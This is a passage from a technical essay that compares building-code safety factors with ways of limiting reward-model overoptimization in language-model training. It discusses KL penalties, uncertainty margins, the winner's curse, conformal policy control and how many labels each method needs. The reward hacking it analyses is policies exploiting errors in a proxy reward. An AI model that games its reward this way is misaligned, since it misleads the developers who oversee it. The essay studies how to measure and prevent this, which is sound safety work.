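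This assumption also limits what the multipliers could do for a reward model. For a 5% bound based on five ensemble members, the table would give k = 2.33 instead of 1.64. But that bound applies to the score a sixth member would give, so it doesn't cover an error that all the members share. Detecting such an error requires a fresh judgement of the answer, which is the equivalent of breaking a beam.

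Other critics think the rules are too cautious when tests are scarce. For large timber components with fewer than ten tests, ISO's *Timber structures — Determination of characteristic values* recommends combining the results with a model of strength to avoid undue conservatism. *Reliability Analysis of Pile designs from Eurocode 7*, a study from Delft, found that prior knowledge can give robust results even with fewer than ten cone tests. It also found that uncertainty about the pile's strength matters much more than uncertainty about the load, so extra measurements are most useful when taken in the ground. Prior knowledge reduces the penalty for a small sample, but it can carry over a mistake from earlier cases that a few local tests are unlikely to expose.

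## Where the comparison with building codes holds and where it breaks

The table pairs the parts of a building code with their closest counterparts in reward optimization.

| Building codes | Reward optimization | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in loads and strengths | Error in the proxy reward | Partial. Loads don't depend on errors in the engineer's formula, but training favours answers whose scores are too high. |
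| Single factor of safety | KL coefficient τ | Partial. One number covers every source of error, but the factor adds strength and τ only limits movement. |
| Partial factor for a class of load or material | Margin or coefficient for a class of answers or prompts | Good |
| Target reliability index β | Overoptimization that developers will tolerate | Poor. Developers have no agreed definition of failure and no long record of accepted designs. |

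Overoptimization is a gradual loss, whereas a beam either carries its load or fails, so developers would have to choose a threshold for failure, such as true reward falling below that of the reference policy. American code writers could base their reliability target on buildings that had stood for decades. According to NIST's account of their work, safety rules based on judgement serve well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because engineers can learn from experience. Developers replace their policies and reward models often, so a KL coefficient that suited the last model is weaker evidence of what will suit the next.

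### Added strength and limited movement

A KL penalty works more like a weight limit on an old bridge, which lowers risk by restricting the bridge's use, than like a safety factor of 1.67, which puts more steel in a beam. The penalty doesn't improve any answer. An engineer can usually make a structure safer by adding material, but a developer who keeps raising the penalty weight τ only gets back the reference policy, along with any faults it had.

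In one respect, though, τ is exactly like a safety factor. The formula for the best policy contains the reward only as r/τ, so multiplying τ by 1.6 has the same effect as dividing every proxy reward by 1.6. The Eurocodes similarly divide the strength of concrete by 1.5.

A partial factor for a class of prompts is therefore a separate τ for that class. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score in the class would not change the policy, because only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect it. A fixed deduction does work for a class of answers, such as refusals or lists, because it lowers their scores relative to other answers to the same prompt.

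The main lesson of the two roofs carries over: a uniform allowance protects unequally when uncertainty is unequal. Suppose a policy receives maths questions and requests for advice equally often. Under the reference policy, true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for both, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on maths and 2 on advice. If everything is normal and independent, two choices of τ give these results:

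| Coefficients | KL in nats: maths / advice | Rise in true reward: maths / advice | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 for both | 0.625 / 2.5 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| τ = 0.5 for maths, 2 for advice | 2.5 / 0.625 | 2 / 0.5 | 1.25 |

With a single KL coefficient τ, the policy moves four times as far from the reference model on advice as on maths. Yet error makes up 80% of the rise in proxy reward on advice, compared with 20% on maths. Using a separate coefficient for each domain gives 25% more true reward at the same average divergence. Köhler and colleagues got a comparable benefit from using separate load factors in the Eurocodes.

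### Selection favours errors

The amount of snow that falls on a roof does not depend on mistakes in the engineer's calculation. Reward optimization, by contrast, makes high-scoring answers more common, and an answer can score high because of an error in the scoring.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for anyone who ranks options by their estimated value. Suppose three projects are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a manager who picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

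The disappointment shrinks as the options become more different, because the chosen option then tends to be the best one. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original figures, 0.22 and 0.00, had understated the problem. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equal options.

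Selection can ruin a margin that looks calibrated. Let true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1 and be independent. In a random sample of answers, only 5% have scores more than 1.645 above their true reward, so a developer might adopt 1.645 as the margin. Among the answers that best-of-n selects, far more exceed it:

| Answers compared | Average error of the winner | Winners whose error exceeds 1.645 |
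|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 81% |

For the best of 100, the margin would have to be about 3.0 to bring the last figure back to 5%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error. The formula multiplies the share of score variance that is error, the standard deviation of the scores, and the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 answers, the average error is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51 = 1.77. Yu and colleagues note that the last factor never exceeds √(2 ln n), so the error grows slowly as n rises, but without limit.

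Selection can inflate measurements even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change to an AI system makes it worse by e, the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation e, and the developer accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. *Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53e on average.

The arithmetic of picking the best of n answers also describes a trained policy fairly well, although the policy doesn't literally choose that way. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label comparisons for proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, both with best-of-n and by reweighting the reference policy's answers. A formula derived from choosing among normal draws using noisy comparisons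 explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

### When a Bayesian estimate survives selection

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with a Bayesian one, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The developer starts with a prior, the distribution of true rewards expected before seeing any scores. Combining the prior with a score gives a posterior, the distribution of true rewards that are plausible given that score.

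In the example, half the variance in scores is error, so an answer that scores s has an expected true reward of s/2, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The average winner among 100 answers scores 3.55. Subtracting the fixed margin of 1.645 gives a supposed lower bound of 1.90, which is above the winner's average true reward of 1.77. The posterior gives a 5% bound of 0.61 at that score. The true reward falls below the posterior's bound 5% of the time, however many answers the developer compares.

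This works because the developer picks the winner using only the scores, which the posterior already takes into account. Knowing that an answer won therefore adds no information about its true reward. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove this for product experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, following an argument Dawid made in 1994. Selection multiplies the numerator and denominator of Bayes's formula by the same factor, which cancels.

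Selection bias doesn't cancel if a company tests one product change many times and analyses only the successful tests, because the discarded results are evidence too. A developer would make the same mistake by scoring an answer ten times with an inconsistent judge and keeping only the highest score.

The posterior also has to be correct, and selection magnifies any mistake in it. Suppose the developer believes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1. The true reward then falls below the supposed 5% bound for 19% of random answers, and for 67% of answers selected as the best of 100.

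The shape of the distributions matters as much as their spread. Mudd and colleagues designed their method to leave very large measured effects almost unchanged. With a prior variance of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the usual formula reduces a measured effect of 10 to 5, while theirs reduces it only to 9.6. This is reasonable where huge effects are rare but real. But a reward model's most extreme scores may well be its worst errors, especially if the errors are heavy-tailed, and a method that left those scores almost unchanged would then deduct too little from the answers that most need a deduction.

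Finally, the posterior has to be right for whichever option the optimizer picks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model passes the usual checks and still fails. The data come from randomly chosen treatments, the model is accurate and calibrated on average, and separate data are available for evaluation. In a simple version, a drug's benefit equals its dose up to 0.99 and drops to zero between 0.99 and 1. A straight line is exactly right for 99% of doses, but the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is greatest and the true benefit is zero.

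A correct estimate of the reward also doesn't guarantee a better choice, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) observes of methods that only correct the evaluation. Halving every score in the example leaves the same answer on top. Under a KL penalty, halving every score is the same as doubling τ. **If uncertainty is equal for every answer, the Bayesian correction is just a larger KL coefficient.**

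The same reasoning explains the different coefficients for maths and advice. True reward makes up 80% of the variance in maths scores and 20% in advice scores. Multiplying the maths scores by 0.8 and the advice scores by 0.2, with τ = 0.4 for both, gives exactly the same policies as using the original scores with coefficients of 0.5 and 2. Uncertainty must differ between answers to the same prompt for a margin to do anything that τ can't.

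### Structures optimized to their limits

Ordinary structural design also involves some selection. An engineer often picks the lightest beam that passes the check, and Slobbe and colleagues allowed for this by calculating reliability at the largest load the code permits. But an engineer chooses from a limited catalogue, while a policy has more possible answers than anyone could list.

The problem becomes more serious when a computer searches for the lightest structure. A thin plate or column under compression can buckle in several ways, each at its own critical load. If one critical load is higher than necessary, the program removes material until all the critical loads are about equal. J.M.T. Thompson and G.W. Hunt, whose *A General Theory of Elastic Stability* appeared in 1973, studied why this is dangerous. A structure whose critical loads are far apart may still carry load after it starts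 to buckle, but when they are close together, the forms of buckling can interact, and a slight imperfection can cause a sudden collapse well below the calculated load.

In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues tested five aluminium panels that a program had optimized using a simplified theory of buckling. In every test, different forms of buckling interacted significantly in the final failure. Other structures can lose even more strength. Small imperfections can reduce a thin cylinder's capacity to a fifth of its theoretical value, and a lattice dome in Bucharest failed at about 40% of the buckling load calculated for a perfect dome.

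Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, work through the case of a single column. Their "naive" approach chooses its width and grade of material so that it would buckle and yield at the same load, exactly the load it has to carry. The simplest version of their model gives these losses of capacity if the column leans slightly:

| Lean | Column 10 times as long as wide | Column 20 times as long as wide |
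|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per metre | 14% | 20% |
| 5 mm per metre | 33% | 45% |

For very small imperfections, the loss grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection. Building the column eight times as accurately therefore removes only three-quarters of the loss.

The naive optimum relies on the formula's assumption that the column is perfectly straight. When Kouhia and colleagues made the optimizer minimize sensitivity to imperfections as well as cost, it chose the weakest material allowed, and therefore a thicker column. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularization, which steers a policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, follows the same principle. Engineers have an advantage because they know which imperfection to put in the calculation, whereas developers often learn what a reward model leaves out only after a policy has exploited it.

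Structural engineers also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, lists vandalism and terrorist attacks among the foreseeable dangers to a building. He calls them extremely difficult to model, because the aim is usually to produce a load greater than the resistance, and leaves them out of his discussion. Reward optimization involves no such intent, but it poses the same statistical problem because the load depends on where the structure is weak.

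### Dangers without probabilities

A correct posterior requires probabilities for every important error, and some engineers doubt that anyone can supply them. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications they don't give an objective chance of failure. Safety factors also guard against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

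*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors traditionally cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of failure, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with statistics, though rarely at the extremes. For example, if a material's strength has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a lognormal and a gamma distribution both give a 5th percentile of about 77. But the probability of a strength below 49 is one in a million under the lognormal distribution and about 11 in a million under the gamma, and test data seldom show which distribution is right.

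The other three dangers on Hansson's list are errors in the theory or its use. He doubts that a calculation could accurately correct for the chance that it is wrong. In his example, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson says a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken, and sailing without lifeboats would then be disastrous.

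Vrouwenvelder answers for the probabilists that structural reliability analysis treats a probability as a degree of belief, not as a measure of objective frequency. This lets engineers combine natural variation and ignorance in one calculation and update both when new evidence arrives. He thinks completely unknown dangers are very rare, and that forgotten or underestimated ones matter more. For these, engineers use robustness, designing a structure so that local damage, whatever its cause, doesn't bring down the whole. If they can estimate how likely the initial damage is, they can include robustness in the calculation too.

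The two sides disagree more about principle than practice. Vrouwenvelder accepts that engineers still rely on robustness and quality control outside the probability calculation, and Hansson accepts that the calculation is useful. They disagree about whether a number based mainly on judgement improves a decision or gives false confidence. The American load factors show that such a number can help, because the team's rough allowance for errors in the occupancy models made the live-load factor larger.

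The same adjustment doesn't work for an uncertainty margin. Suppose an ensemble gives standard deviations of 0.25 for an ordinary answer and 2 for an odd one, and the developer adds an independent allowance of 1 to both for unknown errors. The combined standard deviations are 1.03 and 2.24. The gap between them falls from 1.75 to 1.21, which shrinks the odd answer's extra deduction, so the added caution makes the odd answer more attractive relative to the ordinary one. An allowance for errors that could be anywhere has to go into τ instead.

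Hansson's lifeboat example supports keeping some KL penalty even when an ensemble shows little uncertainty. He wants safety barriers to be independent, so that one still works if another fails. A KL penalty and an ensemble are partly independent because they rely on different evidence, but both can still miss a common, fluent answer that every model in the ensemble overrates.

### Gross error

Human error is the best-documented of the dangers on Hansson's list. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to it. *Causes of Structural Failures with Steel Structures* (2017) draws on investigations of more than 400 cases over four centuries. The usual cause was a gross error rather than an unlucky combination of normal variations, and these errors occurred more often in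 construction than in design. The main form of collapse under ordinary loads was instability, such as buckling.

Partial factors do not account for such errors. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* made this point in 1987, soon after the American codes changed, and argued that any serious attempt to reduce failures would have to deal with errors. Thorburn and MacArthur said more bluntly of the European codes that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk, because adjusting the factors affects economy and everyday performance, while gross error is the greatest danger to the public.

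These figures don't show that the factors are useless, because if factors prevent nearly all failures from ordinary variation, most of the remaining failures will involve errors. The percentages also depend on how far investigators trace the causes. Ren and colleagues complain that construction investigators often stop once they have found someone to blame, without asking whether a tight budget or poor planning made the mistake likely.

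A large safety factor can absorb some errors, as the old masonry rules did for uninspected walls, but it can't make errors less frequent or limit their size. Ren and colleagues cite the engineer D.E. Allen, who judged safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Vrouwenvelder also says that methods for analysing human error are still far from being combined with structural reliability analysis.

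Gross errors can occur in reward optimization too. Suppose a software fault swaps the preferred and rejected answers in every comparison. Every member of an ensemble learns the same reversed scores, so they still agree and the margin hardly changes. A KL limit restricts the damage, but only a tight limit gives much protection, and it would also prevent most of the useful improvement from a correct reward model. If true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the earlier bound lets the average true reward fall by at most 1 with a budget of 0.5 nats, but by up to 4.5 with a budget of 10. Someone who read twenty of the new answers would probably notice the fault at once, so inspection guards against errors of this size with far less sacrifice than either kind of margin.

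### Engineering without a full specification

AI safety researchers disagree about how much, if any, of this engineering practice can transfer to AI. Engineers who build very reliable systems first specify precisely what the system must do. For example, a sensor must report a measurement at fixed intervals within a stated error, and a bridge must stand without swaying too far under given traffic and wind. The engineers understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour, and they compare test results with those predictions to find anything they missed.

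Sceptics argue that nobody could write such a statement for an AI that founds and runs a company, because such an AI would be valuable for doing things its developers hadn't thought of. One reply is that developers need only specify what the system must not do, and that the law already does much of this. The sceptics answer that nobody knows how to design a system that is guaranteed to obey the law.

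Other defenders of the engineering approach set a narrower goal, such as making a model succeed 99.99% of the time on one well-defined task. The dispute is then about whether that reliability would hold when conditions change. A car that never fails on a dry test track may fail on ice, and more tests on the dry track wouldn't reveal the problem. The sceptics think that powerful AI will need high-reliability engineering, but that developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to practise it.

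A third proposal is to engineer only the parts whose properties are known, for example by limiting a system's computing power or building a switch that cuts its electricity. A KL limit is a modest example of this. Developers can state it as a number and estimate it from the probabilities of sampled answers, without deciding what makes an answer good.

Checking an uncertainty margin requires comparing the reward model's scores with the true reward, which nobody has fully defined for most requests. For advice or creative writing, a developer has to rely on a judge, who may make the same mistakes as the reward model. For a maths problem with a known answer, the developer can check the margin directly, but could also use the answer in place of the reward model.

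## What data each approach needs

To set a KL penalty or a margin, developers need to know how wrong the reward model is. To find out, they need judgements they trust more than its scores. The number of judgements required depends on how many values they have to set and on which policy wrote the answers being judged.

### Finding one KL budget

A KL penalty has a single number to set. Developers train policies at several values of the KL coefficient τ, record the KL divergence each one reaches, and have judges assess new answers from each policy. They then keep the KL budget at which true reward peaks.

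Suppose judges compare each policy's answers with the reference policy's. A policy that is no better wins 50% of the time. To detect a true win rate of 52%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the difference (80% power), developers need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 4,900 comparisons

A win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons and one of 60% about 200. Small improvements are expensive to confirm.

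Comparing two trained policies directly takes fewer labels than comparing each with a reference policy. If one beats the reference policy 60% of the time and the other 62%, telling them apart by those win rates takes about 9,300 comparisons per policy. If judges see the two policies' answers side by side, about 4,400 comparisons in total are enough.

The KL budget doesn't have to be exact, because true reward changes slowly near its peak. On Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, half the best budget gives 95% of the maximum gain, and twice the best budget gives 92%. A developer can therefore try a series of budgets, each twice the last. If the series spans the peak, one budget will come within 2% of the maximum gain.

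Picking the policy with the highest measured win rate introduces a small winner's curse. If five policies are equally good and each gets 4,900 comparisons, the highest measured win rate is about 0.8 percentage points too high on average. Testing the chosen policy on new comparisons corrects this.

Developers have to repeat the search when they change the reward model, because the new one has different errors. They also have to repeat it when they change the reference policy, because the same number of nats then leads to different answers. A new mix of tasks requires another search if the tasks need different amounts of restraint, as the helpful and harmless prompts did in Miao and colleagues' experiments. A larger policy may not require a new search. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though they tested only those two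 sizes.

### How the budget grows with the data

More comparisons make a better reward model, which can support a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

Aouad and colleagues derive how the KL budget K should grow with the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p reflects how useful comparisons are across prompts. Developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the reference policy contains no information about them.

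Two limits apply to the gain in true reward. The entropy inequality gives the first, σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. Even a perfect ranking therefore only lets the policy pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. Together, the limits are

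gain in true reward ≤ σ√( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. Developers choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K suitable answers from this set at random and returns the highest-ranked. With a large budget and plenty of data, the gain is about σ√(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Since ln √M is half of ln M, this gain falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The same law holds for noisy judgements that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with answers ranked by their share of wins.

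The gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K), and Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget K in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data supports a budget about 2.3 nats (ln 10) larger.

For example, if p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the limits are 9.9 nats and 4.4σ, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 14%.

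Nobody knows p for a real task, so developers can't use the formula to set a first budget, only as a guide to adjusting one they have already found by measurement. The two bounds can also be far apart at realistic amounts of data. With p at 1% and 100,000 comparisons, ln(p√(2M)) is 1.5 nats, while the upper limit is 7.6.

The model also doesn't explain why true reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy reward is the average true reward given the data, so exceeding the supported budget neither raises nor lowers true reward. With real reward models, exceeding it can lower true reward.

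To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, increasing the number of prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, sampling 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward.

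For the smallest proxy and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better than log M, and the difference was statistically significant. With noise that reversed a third of the labels, the fit still explained 95–96% of the variation.

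These results concern the height of the peak. The experiment didn't test whether the peak moves by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data, so that advice still depends on the theory. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and trained policies to future work.

### Errors by kind of answer

Calibrated margins need more data than a blanket KL penalty because developers have to know how large the reward model's errors are for each kind of answer. The simplest version groups answers into classes, such as refusals, lists and worked calculations, and gives each class its own margin. Trusted judges rate a sample from each class on the reward model's scale, and the developer subtracts their ratings from the model's scores to find the errors.

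If the errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation calculated from n of them has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). This is about 10% with 50 labels per class, but being 95% sure of coming within 10% takes about 190. With the same 50 labels, the average error can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. The average may be more useful because it includes any bias shared by every ensemble member, such as overrating lists.

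Ruling out rare, large errors takes more labels than estimating standard deviations. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that errors exceed the margin in at most 1% of cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no such error in n labels would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 300. If one error does exceed the margin, the developer needs about 470 labels. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 labels with no error above the margin. With 20 classes, the totals are 1,000 labels for the standard deviations, 6,000 for the 1% limit and 60,000 for the 0.1% limit.

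Inconsistency in the judges' ratings also inflates the measured errors. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, the measured standard deviation is 1.12. Developers can correct for this by having two judges rate some of the same answers, estimating the variance of the rating noise from their disagreement, and subtracting it from the measured variance.

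Comparisons carry less information than ratings. If a developer collects 50 comparisons in which the reward model predicts an 86% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, the observed win rate estimates the true rate only to within about 10 percentage points.

### A margin for every answer

The 71% error in a five-member ensemble's variance estimate comes from Hahami and colleagues' formula for relative error, √(2/(K − 1)), where K is here the number of members, not the KL budget. The error is still 47% with ten members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. If an answer's true variance is 1, a five-member ensemble has a one-in-ten chance of estimating it below 0.18 or above 2.4. A deduction proportional to variance could therefore differ thirteenfold between two equally uncertain answers.

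Adding members reduces this sampling error but doesn't reveal shared mistakes. Structural engineers' multipliers for small numbers of tests have the same limitation. To find shared mistakes, developers can group answers by estimated uncertainty and have judges rate some from each group. With ten groups, this takes 500 labels at 50 per group, or 3,000 at 300 per group.

Even these checks can miss errors that cancel out within each level, such as when the ensemble is overconfident about refusals but too cautious about lists. Checking ten levels in each of 20 classes takes 10,000 labels, at 50 for each combination. That is more than many reward models would need to improve noticeably, so the developer might do better to train on the labels.

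### Why the labels must come from the optimized policy

All these counts apply only if the labelled answers resemble the ones the margin will be used on. As in the best-of-100 example, a margin that is too small for 5% of random answers may be too small for 57% of selected ones.

Developers could try to reuse labels on the reference policy's answers by weighting each label by π(y)/π_ref(y), the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the new and reference policies. This is importance sampling, and Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it typically takes about e^KL samples. That is about 150 labels at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10. With far fewer, the sample probably contains none of the answers that matter most.

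*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same threshold to rare events, including a case where the estimate's variance is infinite, but the threshold is a good guide only if the log of the weight is similar for most of the new policy's answers. In the one-in-a-million example, moving a tenth of responses to the bad answer produced a KL divergence of about 1 nat, so by the formula, three samples might be enough, but finding that answer in the reference policy's output would take about a million.

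Labelling the optimized policy's own answers avoids this problem, but the labels go out of date as soon as the policy changes. A developer who uses them to adjust a margin and then retrains must check the new policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a cheaper alternative to repeatedly collecting data from the current policy.

### Labelling again during training

Developers who can afford fresh labels can stop at intervals, collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict that splitting the same distance into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the gold reward, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and b is a coefficient of the curve. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. The prediction assumes that the curve's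 coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to the total.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization generally decreased with each round, but most of the benefit came in the first three, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

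Training each reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

The four rounds used about 4,000 comparisons, fewer than are needed to confirm one 52% win rate. When labels are scarce, it may therefore be better to use them to improve the reward model than to measure its errors precisely. Developers still need to keep some fresh labels out of training, because a reward model's errors on its training data are misleadingly small.

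### Labels that preserve disagreement

The form of the labels matters too. If 70% of judges prefer answer 1, a soft label records that 70%, but a developer who records only the majority's choice trains the reward model to predict 100%.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and p is the forecast probability that an annotator prefers A. If each label records one randomly chosen annotator's preference, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. If every label records the majority's choice, the score becomes (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1.

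Hahami and colleagues recommend the Brier score because the usual training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. But *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the logarithmic loss, which reward models already use, is strictly proper like the Brier score. The problem is therefore the majority label, and either score works with soft labels or with every judge's separate vote. The same paper cites work on skin images in which prediction sets calibrated to majority labels covered the experts' opinions up to 10% less often than intended.

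Gao and colleagues had this problem because their gold model always chose the higher-scoring answer. They corrected the proxies afterwards by rescaling the proxies' scores to fit soft labels on held-out comparisons.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an uncertainty estimate useful. A common test of calibration groups forecasts by confidence and compares each group's average forecast with the outcomes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can pass this test perfectly by always predicting the overall average. The Brier score also depends on resolution, which *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) defines as how well the forecasts separate cases that really differ. An uncertainty margin needs resolution above all, because subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the policy.

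Soft labels mainly improve estimates of how much judges disagree, not of how little the reward model knows about unfamiliar answers.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a margin without assuming a normal distribution. For example, a developer with 99 labelled answers can calculate how far each score exceeds the true reward and use the fifth-largest excess as the margin. If the next answer comes from the same distribution, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the margin.

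Optimization breaks the assumption that the next answer comes from the same distribution as the labelled data. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift, because a model trained on the data determines which inputs come next. They weight each labelled example by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the original one, as in importance sampling, and adjust the weights because the new distribution depends on the training data.

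They tested this on protein design, choosing each protein with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted quality). This is the formula for the best KL-penalized policy with a uniform reference policy and τ = 1/λ. In one test, they trained models on 96 to 384 fluorescent proteins and built intervals meant to contain the true brightness 90% of the time. The intervals did so at least that often, and not much more. With strong optimization and little data, though, many intervals were uninformative because they covered the whole range of possible values.

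A second test, on virus proteins, used 10,000 labelled examples. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7. An interval becomes infinite when the new protein's weight is too large a share of the total weight. With 10,000 labels and a 10% error rate, this happens once a protein is roughly 1,100 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using such results to choose λ, which for a language model would mean choosing τ.

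The guarantee requires that developers know the probability ratios, that the old distribution can produce every input the new one can, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The first condition is easier to meet with language models, because developers can calculate the probability of any answer from the probabilities of its tokens. When exact ratios are unavailable, estimates may be good enough. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) reports a test in which using estimates barely affected coverage.

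The guarantee also holds only on average. An overall error rate of 5% could mean 50% for a tenth of the answers and zero for the rest, so the margin isn't guaranteed for any particular class of answers.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to limit the policy. Developers state how often they will tolerate a fault, such as a false claim. The method caps each answer's probability at c times its probability under a safe reference policy, then rescales the probabilities. It starts with a small c and raises it until the weighted fault rate, estimated from the reference policy's labelled answers, would exceed the tolerance. Developers can apply the cap by rejecting some of the optimized policy's answers, without retraining it.

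As a precaution, the estimate includes one extra faulty answer with the largest possible weight. Suppose 2% of the labelled answers are faulty, weighting leaves that rate unchanged, and the tolerance is 5%. With 1,000 labels, the largest weight can be about 32, which allows at most 3.5 nats of divergence. With 10,000 labels, it can be about 316, which allows at most 5.8 nats. Ten times as many labels therefore allow 2.3 more nats, as in Aouad and colleagues' law, though for a different reason.

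Prinster and colleagues assume that the reference policy already meets the tolerance, that the mix of prompts stays the same, and that replacing one labelled example barely changes c. In practice, they also approximate the weights. If the prompts change, developers may have to recalibrate.

The evidence on language models is still limited. In a test on medical questions, a related method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, keeping the share of false claims within the target and retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Prinster and colleagues tested the cap itself on a 14-million-parameter model that wrote 32-token sequences for a simulated biology problem. The share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without the cap and stayed near the chosen tolerance with it. Moderate caps also slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

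### Requirements side by side

The label counts below come from the calculations above. The class-level figures assume 20 classes, and the answer-level figures assume ten levels of stated uncertainty.

| | One blanket coefficient | Class-level margins | Answer-level margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers estimate | The KL budget at which true reward peaks | The average and spread of errors in each class | How actual errors vary with stated uncertainty |
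| Labels needed | 780 comparisons to detect a 55% win rate, 4,900 to detect 52%, for each pair of policies compared | 1,000 ratings for standard deviations within 10%, 6,000 to limit exceedances to 1% | 500 or 3,000 ratings for the same precision at each level, 10,000 or 60,000 if checked within every class |
| Where the labels come from | Policies trained at each budget | The optimized policy, with enough answers from every class | The optimized policy, including its highest-scoring answers and those with low stated uncertainty |
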